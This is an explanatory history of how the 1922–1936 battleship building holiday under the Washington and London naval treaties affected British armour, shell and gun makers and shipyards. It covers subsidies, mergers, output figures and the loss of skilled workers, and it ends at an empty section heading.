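# How the 1922–1936 battleship building holiday affected shipyards and naval design

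## What the treaty stopped and what a battleship needed

The battleship building holiday was an almost fifteen-year halt in battleship construction by the world's main naval powers. It began with the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. An extension in 1930 continued it until the end of 1936. There were a few exceptions, some for named ships and others under special rights to build. But Britain, the United States and Japan, which had the largest fleets, laid down no new battleships between the end of 1922 and the first day of 1937.

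The halt ended a building race among former allies. The United States was still carrying out a programme that Congress had approved in 1916. In 1920 Japan's parliament had approved the ships needed for a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers (ships with a battleship's guns that gave up some armour for speed), and Britain was about to start four large battlecruisers. None of them could pay for this comfortably. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a short history for the US Navy, rank money as the largest motive for stopping: the American war boom had given way to a deep recession, and voters wanted less military spending.

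### The rules

The ban covered "capital ships", which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers. For new construction, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches in calibre. The official British text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), required the signatories to abandon their building programmes and, with some exceptions, to lay no capital ship keel for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened in Washington.

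The treaty named the capital ships each power could keep: eighteen for the United States, twenty-two for the British Empire and ten for Japan. These three had to dispose of all their others, finished or not. The American scrapping list included thirteen ships still under construction. Japan gave up six unfinished ships and eight it had not yet begun, and Britain gave up four listed only as building or projected. From the treaty's entry into force on 17 August 1923, owners had six months to make the condemned ships useless for war and eighteen months to sink them or break them up, though each navy could convert one into a target instead.

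The treaty limited ships built after the halt to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It measured tonnage by "standard displacement", a new measure defined as the weight of the complete ship, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Designers could therefore add fuel freely, but all armour, guns and machinery counted against the limit. The treaty also capped each fleet's replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

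The treaty allowed a capital ship to be replaced twenty years after its completion, and its successor could be laid down three years before that. Under the schedule in the treaty's tables, Britain and the United States would each lay down two ships in 1931, two in 1932, one in 1933, two in 1934, one in 1935 and two in 1936, and each ship would take three years to build. As first written, the treaty meant that the makers of armour and heavy guns would have few orders for about ten years, then steady orders from a known date.

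Exports were a small exception in the meantime. A yard in a signatory country could still build a battleship for a state outside the treaty, provided the ship stayed within the same limits on size and armament.

### The exceptions

Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship with 16-inch guns that had entered service only weeks before the conference, and the United States and Britain wanted equivalents. The United States finished two ships of the *West Virginia* class already under construction and scrapped two older ones in exchange. Britain had nothing comparable under construction, so the treaty let it build two ships of up to 35,000 tons, and it scrapped four old ships when the new ones were ready. The new ships, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, were the only British battleships begun during the holiday.

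France and Italy, which had older and smaller fleets, could each lay down 35,000 tons of capital ships in each of 1927, 1929 and 1931, but neither did so on schedule. Any power that lost a capital ship by accident could replace it immediately. To save money, each power could also convert two hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Some of the largest unfinished battlecruisers survived this way.

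The treaty also allowed navies to rebuild old battleships, but only to protect them against air and submarine attack. It permitted up to 3,000 tons of extra weight per ship for thicker decks to resist bombs and for bulges, hollow compartments along the hull that absorb torpedo explosions. It barred changes to side armour and to the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. However, France and Italy could increase both armour and calibre within the same allowance, and Britain could finish work on the armour of the battlecruiser *Renown*. Navies interpreted the clause loosely. The United States raised the elevation of the guns in its *Nevada* class over British protests that this broke the treaty, and all three large navies put new machinery, which the clause did not mention, into old hulls. Reconstruction brought industry occasional orders for deck plate and boilers, but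 very little work for the makers of heavy guns.

### The extension of 1930 and the end of the halt

The steady flow of orders never came, because in April 1930, with the world economy collapsing, the five powers signed a second treaty in London. Under its first article, as transcribed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they gave up the right to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. This removed ten British and ten American battleships from the building schedule. France and Italy each kept the right to build the 70,000 tons they could have laid down in 1927 and 1929 but had not. Italy did not ratify the treaty until 6 November 1936, eight weeks before the halt ended, according to UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a record of signatures and ratifications.

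The London treaty also shrank the existing fleets. Britain gave up five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one, which left them with fifteen, fifteen and nine respectively. For training, each country could keep one of the ships it gave up, with part of its armour, guns and boilers removed.

Italy was first to use its reserved tonnage for full-sized ships. It laid down two in 1934, and France answered with the *Richelieu* in 1935 (Naval Gazing, *Interwar Naval Diplomacy*, 2019). France already had two smaller battleships under construction, so the *Richelieu* took France past its 70,000 tons. Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to America's Best History, and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. A last treaty, signed that year without Japan or Italy, kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered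 the gun limit to 14 inches. The gun limit would return to 16 inches unless all five Washington powers had joined by April 1937, according to Naval Gazing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 1921 | The Washington conference opens; the ten-year ban counts from this day |
| 6 February 1922 | Five powers sign the Washington treaty |
| December 1922 | Britain lays down *Nelson* and *Rodney* |
| 17 August 1923 | The treaty takes effect |
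| 22 April 1930 | The London treaty extends the halt to the end of 1936 |
| 1934 | Italy lays down two battleships; in December Japan gives notice |
| 1935 | France lays down *Richelieu* |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty expires |
| 1 January 1937 | Britain lays down *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* |
| October 1937 | The United States lays down *North Carolina* |
| November 1937 | Japan lays down *Yamato* |

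### The parts of a battleship

The effect of such a halt on industry depends on what else the plant can make. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, a thesis on the British naval arms industry, describes a major warship as often a one-off product, with thousands of bespoke components, that cost several million pounds and took several years to build. Even ships of the same class were usually built in yards many miles apart so that the navy would get them sooner, and mass production never became possible. Few firms could do the work, but making some parts of a battleship depended much more on battleship orders than making others.

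The hull was the part of a battleship that depended least on battleship orders, because an ocean liner needed much the same facilities and labor. Building a battleship's hull required a slipway long and strong enough for 35,000 tons, heavy cranes, and a large force of platers and riveters. John Brown's yard at Clydebank built the battlecruiser *Hood* and later the liner *Queen Mary*. Britain divided the work between private firms and the royal dockyards, and the United States and Japan also used both private and navy-owned yards. Miller, however, describes a vast difference between firms that built only simple cargo ships and those that worked on *Hood*.

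Engines had a civilian market too. Battleships of this period ran on steam turbines, which the larger shipbuilders made in their own engine works. In America, electrical manufacturers such as General Electric also supplied them. Liners and power stations used turbines, so engineers had customers for better boilers and turbines throughout the years when nobody was ordering battleships.

Armour had almost no civilian market, since merchant shipowners did not want it. It was thick alloy steel plate, and the best of it had a face hardened with carbon and heat to break up shells, and a back tough enough not to crack. Making it took very large presses and furnaces, long treatment, and workers who knew from experience how a plate would behave. A handful of steel firms made it in Britain, among them Vickers and Beardmore. Bethlehem, Carnegie and Midvale made it in the United States, and the Japanese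 navy produced its own at its Kure arsenal. The melting furnaces and presses could also make other heavy steel goods.

A heavy gun was built from forged steel tubes, shrunk one over another, which machinists bored and rifled on very long lathes. Forges could also sell turbine rotors and propeller shafts to civilian buyers, but the rifling machines had no civilian work. *Armaments Firms, the State*, a study of British procurement before 1914, names Vickers, Armstrong, Beardmore, Cammell Laird and the Coventry Ordnance Works among the main armament contractors, several of which also built ships or made steel. The American navy had its own gun factory in Washington, and Kure made guns as well as armour.

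Most of a battleship's gun mounting lies below the deck, beneath the steel box visible from outside. This rotating structure is several storeys deep, with hoists that lift shells and propellant from the magazines, rammers that load them, and hydraulic or electric machinery that trains and elevates the guns. With its armour, each of *Nelson*'s three mountings weighed more than a destroyer. Fitters erected each mounting in a pit at the works, tested it, took it apart and reassembled it in the ship. In Britain most of this work, which had no civilian customers, belonged to two firms, Armstrong at Elswick on the Tyne and Vickers at Barrow.

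Finally, a battleship needed fire control, the equipment for hitting a moving target many miles away. Optical range-finders measured the distance, one crew aimed all the guns from a director sight high in the ship, and mechanical computers predicted where the target would be when the shells landed. Instrument firms such as Barr and Stroud in Glasgow and the Ford Instrument Company in New York made this equipment. Their optical and precision skills had some civilian uses, but only the armed forces needed gunnery computers.

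A country could thus keep its slipways full of liners and still be unable to finish a battleship, because the last component to arrive, the bottleneck, sets the completion date for the whole ship. The treaty did leave the specialists some work. Navies could still build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which needed their own mountings and fire control but not 16-inch guns or foot-thick plate.

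### Other pressures, and the two effects to look for

The industry was already losing work before the treaty. Demobilisation after November 1918 ended the war orders for which armament firms had expanded. Budget cuts followed, and *Planning and Profits*, the book that grew out of Miller's thesis of the same name, lists Treasury opposition to new ships before 1931 as a cause of the decline in private manufacturing capability. British planners worked from 1919 under the Ten Year Rule, which assumed that the empire would fight no major war for ten years. From 1928 the government restarted the ten years every day, until ministers dropped the rule in 1932. Shipyards had meanwhile replaced so many of the merchant ships sunk in the war that the 1920s began with more cargo space than trade could fill. The Depression then cut both merchant orders and tax revenue. How much of the damage the treaty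 caused is disputed, and Naval Gazing says fleets would probably not have been significantly larger without it.

A halt can cause erosion or overhang in a technology. *Erosion* is the loss of plant, skilled people or working knowledge while work is stopped, which makes the restart slower or the product worse. Miller records that when Beardmore's warship business failed in 1930, a British government committee worried about this kind of loss and whether the country could prepare for war without the business. *Overhang* is the unused potential that builds up when the inputs to a technology keep improving while the technology itself stands still, so that builders can make a fast jump once the halt ends. Turbines, which improved in liners and power stations, are an obvious candidate. People who argue about a pause in the development of artificial intelligence fear one or both of these effects.

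Erosion and overhang could occur in the same ship, since a navy might have better engines than ever but too few works to build its gun mountings. Erosion should be visible in dates and prices, for instance in ships that took much longer to build than the three years the treaty's tables had allowed. Overhang is harder to establish because it requires comparing the battleships of 1937 with those the same navies would have reached if they had kept building steadily.

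## British armour, gun and shell makers without orders

If a building halt damages an industry, the harm should appear first in firms that have nothing else to sell. Several such British firms were in Sheffield. Lord Aberconway, the chairman of John Brown, estimated that the city made about 70 per cent of the armour for British warships before 1914. John Brown and Cammell Laird made armour there, Thomas Firth and Hadfields made armour-piercing shells, and Vickers also had a large works. Armstrong, based mainly on the Tyne, and Beardmore, based mainly on the Clyde, brought the number of British companies making heavy armour to five.

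The armour trade had already collapsed before the treaty and had been waiting three years for a recovery when the treaty came. *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930* (Corker, 2016), a thesis based on the companies' own records, puts Cammell's armour output at 7,412 tons in 1914 and 128 tons in 1920. Cammell lost money on armour in 1919, 1920 and 1921. Brown announced in 1920 that it had no further use for its armour department and offered the plant to the government.

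### The orders of October 1921

The recovery seemed to have arrived in August 1920, when the Admiralty, which ran the navy, invited Vickers, Armstrong, Cammell and Brown to discuss four battlecruisers of about 45,000 tons. All four firms were to share the armour. Brown's managers wanted a plant that could produce 5,000 to 7,000 tons a year, and the company set aside £25,000 to handle plates of the size the new ships needed. In October 1921 it received an order for 9,700 tons of armour, which it expected to keep its armour shops busy for two years, and a contract to build one of the ships at Clydebank.

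The government suspended the orders in November, within weeks of placing them. On 9 November, three days before the Washington conference opened, Cammell's directors had met to consider a £250,000 scheme to modernise their armour department. They dropped it on 7 December. That decision may have done more lasting harm than the lost tonnage, because Cammell then had to keep in reserve plant that its own directors thought was out of date. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, an article on the same four Sheffield companies, reports that Beardmore, further north, had £4.2 million of orders on its books by November 1921 and carried out £11,000 worth.

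About 40,000 people in Sheffield were then out of work. In early 1922 a director of Brown, unnamed in the company's papers, wrote a memorandum asking the government to let work continue until it had decided what to do with the ships, as he said the Americans and Japanese were doing. The request failed, but the firms did get a share of the work on the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. Brown received an order for 3,500 tons of armour in late 1922, little more than a third of what it had lost, and Cammell won the contract to build the *Rodney* at its Birkenhead shipyard. Cammell's chairman, Lionel Hichens, told shareholders that the company had been "fortunate – or unfortunate – enough" to get it.

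Corker gives annual armour output for both firms. Brown's figures are for years beginning in April and Cammell's are for calendar years.

| Year | John Brown (tons) | Cammell (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 5,859 | 2,231 |
| 1921 | 283 | 118 |
| 1922 | 841 | 746 |
| 1923 | 477 | 141 |
| 1924 | 1,836 | 744 |
| 1925 | 2,334 | 3,003 |
| 1926 | 478 | 1,192 |
| 1927 | 466 | 727 |
| 1928 | 162 | 137 |
| 1929 | 3 | – |

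The two battleships account for most of the rise in the middle of the decade. Even with them, Cammell made less armour in the seven years from 1922 to 1928 than in 1914 alone. Hichens said in 1929 that the company used to think its armour shops empty if they handled less than about 6,000 tons a year, and that they now handled perhaps a couple of hundred. In June 1930 Aberconway told Brown's shareholders that the Admiralty had ordered less than 50 tons in the previous year. The average price of Brown's armour rose from £97 a ton in 1916–17 to £265 in 1928–29, probably in part because the cost of a large plant was now spread over very few plates.

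### Why the plant had no other use

Armour works made the best plates from steel alloyed with nickel and chromium, which they cast as a huge ingot and then forged or rolled. Furnacemen kept one face of the plate in contact with carbon at high heat for days or weeks, so that the carbon soaked into it. While the plate was still soft enough to work, a press bent it to the shape of the hull, and machinists cut the edges and bolt holes. Finally, furnacemen heated the face much more than the back and quenched the plate with water. This left the face too hard to machine, so a plate that warped or cracked in the quench could waste months of work.

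Cammell had a 12,000-ton press for bending plates, but it did not fully control the process of making armour. In a 1921 patent, the company complained that every known method of adding carbon to steel too often gave irregular results. Sir Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, the Admiralty's chief ship designer, had warned in 1919 that armour depended on the men who handled the plates as well as on chemists and metallurgists, and that Britain would fall behind if it did not provide for them.

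An armour-piercing shell needed a nose hard enough to bite into plate and a body tough enough to get through without cracking. If the body cracked, the explosive inside would not go off properly. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, many British shells that struck armour at an angle failed to get through intact. Hadfields and Firth agreed in 1917 to share their research and designed a new cap for the nose, with a hard point and progressively softer steel behind it. Hundreds of ordinary engineering works had learned to make high-explosive shell for the army during the war, but by 1920 Hadfields and Firth were the only private firms in Sheffield still making shells of any kind.

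Hadfields valued its special shell machinery at £500,000 and insisted that none of it was suitable for commercial work. Firms seeking a subsidy had good reason to say this, but some did find commercial uses for their plant. Cammell converted its shell shops to make light forgings, and Firth's gun works, which was mostly a forge, was making commercial goods again in 1919. The forges therefore had other customers, unlike the hardening shops. Conversion was also hard to reverse. Hichens warned in 1920 that if Cammell left the armour trade, it would have to scrap the whole plant and start afresh.

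### Paying firms to stay ready

The Admiralty knew this but was slow to act. In October 1919 Hadfields proposed either a subsidy of £50,000 a year or enough orders to keep a fifth of its shell capacity in use, but the talks produced no new agreement. The Admiralty had said earlier that year that it did not yet know what types of shell it would want. It kept extending Hadfields' pre-war contract, usually by six months at a time, until the contract lapsed in 1922.

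In March 1922, a month after the treaty was signed, the Admiralty agreed terms with both shell makers. Hadfields would receive five-eighths of the navy's orders for armour-piercing shell and Firth three-eighths. In return, each firm had to keep its plant and trained staff until the end of 1925, with enough skilled men to work double shifts. Hadfields had to be able to make 250 shells a week for 15-inch or 16-inch guns, and Firth 150, besides many more of smaller calibres. Corker thinks the agreement may never have been written down, since it appears in letters but not in Hadfields' file of contracts. The parties renewed it in January 1926 for five years, on the new condition that government inspectors could enter the hardening shops, which both companies disliked.

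The armour makers waited three years longer. Hichens had asked for a subsidy in 1922, saying that Cammell could not keep its armour shops idle for ten years, and he was still complaining in March 1925 that the government had no policy. The Admiralty and the firms reached a one-year agreement later that year and renewed it annually into the 1930s. The firms promised to keep enough plant and skilled staff to make a minimum quantity of armour each year, and to do experimental work when the Admiralty wanted it. The Admiralty promised to buy armour only from them as long as their price, quality and delivery were satisfactory. In the first year it paid £86,000 each to Vickers and Armstrong, £49,078 to Brown and £41,365 to Cammell.

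The four payments came to about £262,000, roughly what Cammell alone had planned to spend on modernisation in 1921. That was enough to keep old plant standing but left little to replace it. The payments did not make the business profitable either. Brown missed its annual dividend in 1926 for the first time in fifty years. Cammell made a loss every year from 1925 to 1928 and used up the £300,000 it had put aside from wartime profits. In September 1925, during the first year of the agreement and the busiest stretch of the decade, Brown shut all its armour-treatment shops for the month because they had so little work.

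The shell agreement worked better, though its terms had little to do with that. The navy had to replace shells that wore out or were fired in practice, so it kept buying them for old ships when it bought no new ones. Navy orders to Hadfields averaged £280,000 a year from 1923 to 1928, slightly more than the value of all the company's armour-piercing orders in 1913, although prices had risen since 1913. In 1929 navy orders fell to £98,000.

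Exports also helped. In 1924 Hadfields signed a £350,000 contract to supply armour-piercing shell to the Japanese navy, worth about £50,000 a year until 1930. Japan also got a licence to use the company's patents, and some Japanese students trained in Sheffield before going to work at the Kure arsenal. Augustus Clerke, a Hadfields director, told the Admiralty that the company had accepted the students reluctantly because it needed the work to maintain its employees' skills. The Admiralty allowed the contract, which reduced the number of orders it had to find for Hadfields itself but also passed British shell-making expertise to a navy that Britain might have to fight.

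Shell research continued through the halt. When a shell struck armour at an angle, its base tended to break, which could split the chamber that held the explosive. A groove that Hadfields patented in 1922 solved the problem for impacts at 20 degrees from perpendicular but failed when the tests became harder and the angle rose to 30 degrees. In 1930 Clerke and Sir Robert Hadfield, the company's chairman, moved the explosive chamber further forward and left a hollow space behind it, so the base could crack without damaging the charge. This "relief base" remained standard in British armour-piercing shell until after the Second World War. Firth was also working on the problem, but the Admiralty's secrecy rules stopped it from patenting a design in 1927, so the patents probably understate how much research the two firms did.

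It is harder to say whether the armour agreement preserved quality. Corker reports no trial in which the same shells were fired at plates made before 1922 and after 1930, which would be a fair test. Knowledge of the alloys probably survived, because stainless steel kept Sheffield's metallurgists busy throughout the 1920s, and its main alloying metals, chromium and nickel, are the same as those in armour. A Sheffield laboratory shared by Brown and Firth had discovered stainless steel just before the war, and in 1924 it developed the best-known type, with 18 per cent chromium and 8 per cent nickel. But work on stainless steel gave nobody practice in bending and quenching a plate a foot thick. The men who did that had the *Nelson* and the *Rodney* to work on until about 1926, and very little battleship armour for the following decade.

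The Admiralty's spending suggests that private capacity was not its first priority. Its payments to private firms for armaments fell from £4.2 million in 1920–21 to £0.8 million in 1930, while spending at the government's own factories fell only from £1.8 million to £1.5 million. This reduced the private share from 70 per cent to 36 per cent. Government factories made guns and shells but not heavy armour, so protecting them did not help preserve the armour plant, which would be hardest to replace.

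### People, records and boards

Specialists began leaving well before the mergers. The official history of Vickers, quoted by Corker, records that after the treaty the company moved as many skilled men as it could to other work but still had to dismiss many of the rest. The historian thought this did more harm than the numbers suggest, because it broke up an organisation and, worst of all, made everyone in the company fear for its survival. Procurement officers came to fear the scattering of research and production staff and the loss of their records more than the loss of plant. Those records had never been complete, and no reports of Hadfields' and Firth's shell trials in the 1920s survive, if anyone wrote them. Much of what the trials taught therefore depended on the people who had been there.

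Captain Tolmie Tresidder, an armour specialist who joined Brown's board in 1891, moved away from armour without leaving the company. During the war he improved the hardening of plates and invented a mesh that stripped the caps from incoming shells, but his patents in the later 1920s were for micrometers and instruments for measuring angles. He retired in 1930. Major Harry Strang, Firth's shell expert, resigned from its board that year, though the company kept him as a consultant for £500 a year.

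The companies' boards shrank and their members grew older. Before the war these companies had quickly replaced departing directors who had technical knowledge or connections with the armed forces, but during the 1920s they mostly left the seats empty. Hadfields' board fell from twelve members to seven between 1919 and 1930, and Brown's from ten to seven. By 1928 Brown's directors had served an average of 22 years, and Aberconway had served for 45. In the decade after 1919, the four firms appointed only one director with a military or government background, Captain Thomas Crease, who joined Brown's board in 1928.

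*Continuity and Change* blames these boards for some of the decline, arguing that they clung to the hope that the pre-war arms trade would return and considered no other strategy. This seems too harsh, since the same companies' laboratories were working on stainless and heat-resisting steels, and Hadfields tried making cars, mostly without success. It was also reasonable for a board with hardly any orders, but with subsidies for staying ready, to wait to see whether battleship building resumed in 1931, as the treaty provided. The ageing of the boards looks more like a result of the lost market than a separate cause of the decline, although it left the companies with few leaders who had new ideas or recent contacts in the navy.

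### Mergers and the survey of 1933

Armament makers merged in three steps, two before the London treaty took away the orders expected from 1931 and one within months after it. In 1927 Vickers and Armstrong combined their armaments businesses as Vickers-Armstrongs. In 1929 Cammell, Vickers and Vickers-Armstrongs combined their steelworks in the English Steel Corporation. In December 1930 Firth took over John Brown's steelmaking and became Firth-Brown. John Brown remained a shipbuilder and controlled the new company's shares. These mergers reduced the five armour makers to three: English Steel, Firth-Brown and Beardmore. Hadfields was the only Sheffield arms firm to stay independent.

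The number of firms making heavy gun mountings had started to fall earlier. Brown, Cammell and the Fairfield shipyard had founded the Coventry Ordnance Works in 1905 to make complete naval guns and mountings, but it ran at a loss before the war. In December 1918 Hichens, chairman of both the works and Cammell, asked the government to keep the works as the core of a future arms industry, because with an empty order book he was struggling to keep skilled staff. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, answered in January 1919 that the government would not need it. By then the works had become part of the new English Electric Company, which gave up making arms. English Electric also disposed of a works at Scotstoun in Glasgow, the only place where the owners could fit mountings to battleships. The Coventry works closed in 1922 and went into liquidation in 1925. The government had made its decision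 nearly three years before the Washington conference, so the treaty did not cause this loss, but it removed any reason to reverse it. After the merger of 1927, only one company still made heavy gun mountings.

In March 1933 the Principal Supply Officers' Committee, which planned wartime weapons supply, surveyed what remained of the arms industry. Miller reproduces its findings on twelve firms that had made armaments in 1914. The Coventry works, the Darlington Forge and the London Small Arms Company had gone out of business, and Vickers had absorbed Armstrong. Cammell had "vastly reduced capacity", Beardmore kept only a nucleus, with small orders for naval guns, and Brown no longer made gun forgings. Firth and Hadfields had only small orders for shell. Vickers was the only firm left that could take large orders of all kinds. A companion list named Vickers-Armstrongs and Beardmore as the makers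 of heavy guns, and Vickers-Armstrongs as the only maker of turret mountings. Guns and turrets could account for about 40 per cent of a warship's cost, so Britain now depended on one company for some of the most expensive work in any battleship.

The survey is an imperfect guide to capacity. Officials responsible for spotting supply problems compiled it at the bottom of the Depression, and several entries describe a firm's orders rather than what it could have made. It also counted companies rather than works, so Vickers-Armstrongs counted once although it had inherited the mounting shops at both Elswick and Barrow. Packard (2009) takes a more favourable view in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*. He argues that Vickers led a reorganisation that cut the number of manufacturers but modernised the industry and left a fairly efficient nucleus that could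 expand in an emergency. On that view, the mergers concentrated work that had been spread too thinly to keep any firm in practice.

Packard's argument is stronger for armour than for mountings. Three armour makers received annual payments from the Admiralty and had at least a base to expand from, even if some of their plant was out of date. Efficiency did little to protect the supply of mountings, because building several battleships at once would take more erecting pits and fitters than one company had any reason to keep. When the Admiralty laid down its next battleships in January 1937, every main turret had to come from Vickers-Armstrongs.

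## British shipyards and their workers

A shipyard had more ways than an armour works to survive without battleship orders, because it could build liners and cruisers instead. The navy's leaders doubted that this work would keep specialist workers together. In 1920 Admiral David Beatty, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy, warned that "specially skilled labour, accustomed to special warship work" was already dispersing, and that such men would be harder to find the longer Britain put off building warships. D'Eyncourt predicted that a total stop would cause "a serious deficiency of trained shipbuilding staff and mechanics".

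Miller, who quotes both men, points out that Britain had no experience of a long gap in naval orders. Private yards had received orders often enough since the 1880s to keep their specialists and renew their machinery, so nobody knew how much skill would be lost. Both men also had their own reasons to warn of lost skills, since Beatty wanted more ships and d'Eyncourt had worked for two warship builders and later joined Armstrong's board.

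### A steady rate or a complete stop

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed the ten-year halt on the opening day of the Washington conference. Beatty, who was there to advise the British delegation, accepted the cuts to existing fleets but objected to the halt. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993) reconstructs the argument from Admiralty and Cabinet records. Beatty wrote that the war had already imposed a five-year break in battleship building, because Britain had needed anti-submarine vessels more, and that this had almost ruined the armament firms. He argued that ten more years would require a large subsidy, which would reduce the savings, and that the halt would end in "a hectic period of feverish building" that cost more than a small, steady programme.

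In a memorandum of 13 November 1921, the Admiralty's staff in Washington argued that when the halt ended, governments would all want to replace ageing ships and would find that their industries had shrunk. They would have to revive armour and gun works at great expense, and might build as many as six ships at a time for six or seven years. The staff proposed "a low and steady rate of ship construction" instead. Over twenty years, keeping two docks always occupied would give roughly the same output as occupying six docks for seven years (forty dock-years against forty-two), with a third of the docks. The staff thought this would also make rivals less nervous, since each country would have less capacity for a sudden burst of building. After consulting the main arms manufacturers, the Admiralty settled on two ships every three years.

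Lloyd George turned the idea down on 15 November. He cabled that the "sovereign virtue" of the holiday was that building would stop completely. He would rather pay subsidies to preserve plant than spoil the effect on world peace, and he accepted that Britain might have to expand its shipbuilding suddenly when the halt ended. The government therefore knowingly accepted the risk that shipbuilding capacity would erode. Lloyd George also thought battleships were increasingly vulnerable to submarines, so he valued the ability to build them less than Beatty did.

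The final treaty partly met the Admiralty's demands. Under Hughes's first plan, Britain would have laid down fourteen ships between 1932 and 1934, and Beatty told the delegation that British yards could not build fourteen at once even in 1921. The treaty spread ten ships over six years and let Britain build the *Nelson* and the *Rodney* in the meantime. However, shipyards received little in subsidies. In 1924 the Admiralty asked for £5 million to provide naval work and reduce unemployment. The Treasury cut the sum by two-thirds and refused to renew it in later years.

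### The order books empty

Before the Washington negotiations, British yards had nearly £12 million of naval orders in hand. Six months after the signing they had £721,000, a fall of 94 per cent. The biggest losses were the four battlecruisers, which the Admiralty had ordered from John Brown, Beardmore, Fairfield and Swan Hunter. The two replacements went to other yards, the *Nelson* to Armstrong and the *Rodney* to Cammell Laird.

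Miller calculates that Britain launched around 300,000 tons of naval vessels between 1920 and the start of rearmament in 1936, an average of less than 20,000 tons a year. The average was 135,000 tons in the five years before the First World War, but Britain was then in an arms race with Germany. The previous decade is a fairer comparison, and its average of 82,000 tons was still more than four times the interwar rate. The *Nelson* and the *Rodney* made up about a fifth of the tonnage launched between 1920 and 1936.

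Unfinished liners delayed the full effect on the yards. Peebles (1986), in *Warship Building on the Clyde*, a financial study of the Scottish yards, shows that owners who had suspended work on liners in 1921 let it resume after unions accepted large wage cuts. Fairfield completed six big liners, the last in 1925–26, and had between 20 and 28 per cent of the price of each left after paying for labour and materials. But from the end of the war to spring 1924 it won only one large new merchant order, the *Aorangi*, which earned a net profit of £855.

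New work at John Brown's Clydebank yard quickly became unprofitable, according to Peebles's figures. The last column gives the part of the price left to cover overheads and profit.

| Orders taken by Clydebank | Number | Total price | Left for overheads and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the war to May 1920 | 16 | £11,576,628 | 19.3% |
| June 1920 to November 1922 | 4 | £1,107,015 | 7.3% |
| November 1922 to March 1925 | 10 | £1,341,704 | a loss of £121,504 |

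Clydebank took some of this work mainly to keep its people. In 1922 it accepted two cable-laying ships to employ "the nucleus of our best and oldest established men". By November 1924 it had disbanded its principal ironwork squad, which set up heavy frames and plating, because it had no work for them. The best of these men were building an Italian liner, the *Conte Biancamano*, at Beardmore's yard nearby, and Clydebank's managers worried that they would leave the district when she was finished. That winter Clydebank laid down a tanker without a buyer. Men from a disbanded squad could stay in practice on the Clyde only while another yard there had a large ship to build.

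Building simpler ships was a poor way to preserve skill. Sir Thomas Bell, who managed Clydebank, said in December 1923 that cheap cargo-ship builders were quoting only the bare cost of labour and materials. He said his yard could not match them because the same shop could not do such rough work and still meet the standard required for liner and warship turbines. Clydebank stopped bidding for ordinary steam cargo boats and waited for better ships, so its men were sometimes idle when work was available.

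Almost a third of British shipyard workers were unemployed at the end of 1923, after nearly full employment in 1920. In 1928, one of the better years of the decade, the unemployment rate still rose from 20.6 per cent in January to 32.6 per cent in November. These rates cover the whole industry, which was also suffering from a slump in merchant shipbuilding, and do not separate men who could fit armour from men who riveted cargo ships.

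### Cruisers in place of battleships

Cruisers were the best substitute for battleships, since the Washington treaty limited their size but not their number. In 1924 the Admiralty calculated that Britain would need at least 46 new cruisers within ten years, mainly to protect trade routes and replace worn-out ships. Winston Churchill, who became chancellor of the exchequer that November, thought war with Japan unlikely and opposed the expense. Several senior naval officers threatened to resign, and in July 1925 the Cabinet compromised on seven cruisers over two years.

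Only three of the seven went to private firms. The Admiralty had to pay the overheads of the royal dockyards whether or not they had any work, so it was cheaper to fill them first. Miller counts nineteen cruisers from 1922 to 1931, nine of them built by private yards. John Brown and Fairfield received two each, and Vickers, Palmers, Cammell Laird, Beardmore and Hawthorn Leslie one each. The only other naval work for private yards was nineteen destroyers, fifteen submarines (twelve built by Vickers) and some small support ships. The five battleships of the rearmament programme were later worth almost as much to the private industry as all its naval work between February 1922 and September 1931.

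The few cruiser orders mattered a great deal to the yards that got them. John Brown's order for two cruisers for the Australian navy arrived in the spring of 1925, a few months after the yard had disbanded its ironwork squad. The two ships left £369,211 for overheads and profit, or 16.7 per cent of the price. Fairfield's margin on the *Norfolk*, laid down in 1927, was 27.5 per cent on the same measure. Peebles notes that a large naval contract also kept part of a yard's skilled workforce busy for two or three years.

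Building cruisers and liners kept most shipyard trades in practice. Liners provided work for platers and riveters, while cruisers also needed naval wiring, magazines and watertight subdivision. Engine builders may have had more demanding work than battleships provided, since the turbines of Fairfield's cruiser *Berwick* developed 80,000 horsepower, compared with 45,000 for the battleship *Nelson*.

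The *Nelson*'s thickest side armour measured 14 inches, while the cruisers had only a few inches over their most vital parts. A battleship yard had to supply exact patterns for each armour plate long before the plate was ready to fit. Once a plate had been hardened, a mistake in its pattern could mean rebuilding the structure behind it or ordering a new plate. Heavy turrets required similar precision. The yard built a circular support deep into the hull, with a level track on top for the turret to turn on. A cruiser's twin 8-inch mounting weighed about 200 tons, while each of the *Nelson*'s heavy mountings weighed about 1,500.

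The men at Armstrong and Cammell Laird did this work until 1927, when the two battleships were finished. Clydebank last did it on the *Hood*, which it completed in 1920. A fitter who finished his apprenticeship on the *Hood* at twenty-one would have been thirty-eight when the yard began its next battleship in 1937, and anyone much younger would have had to learn the work from men like him. The reconstruction of old battleships gave some workers practice with armour and turrets, but most of it took place in the royal dockyards. Beatty and d'Eyncourt were therefore right about a narrow group of skills. They also feared that Britain would run out of people able to build complex warships, but they underestimated the skills that building cruisers and liners would preserve.

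### Price cuts, exports and locomotives

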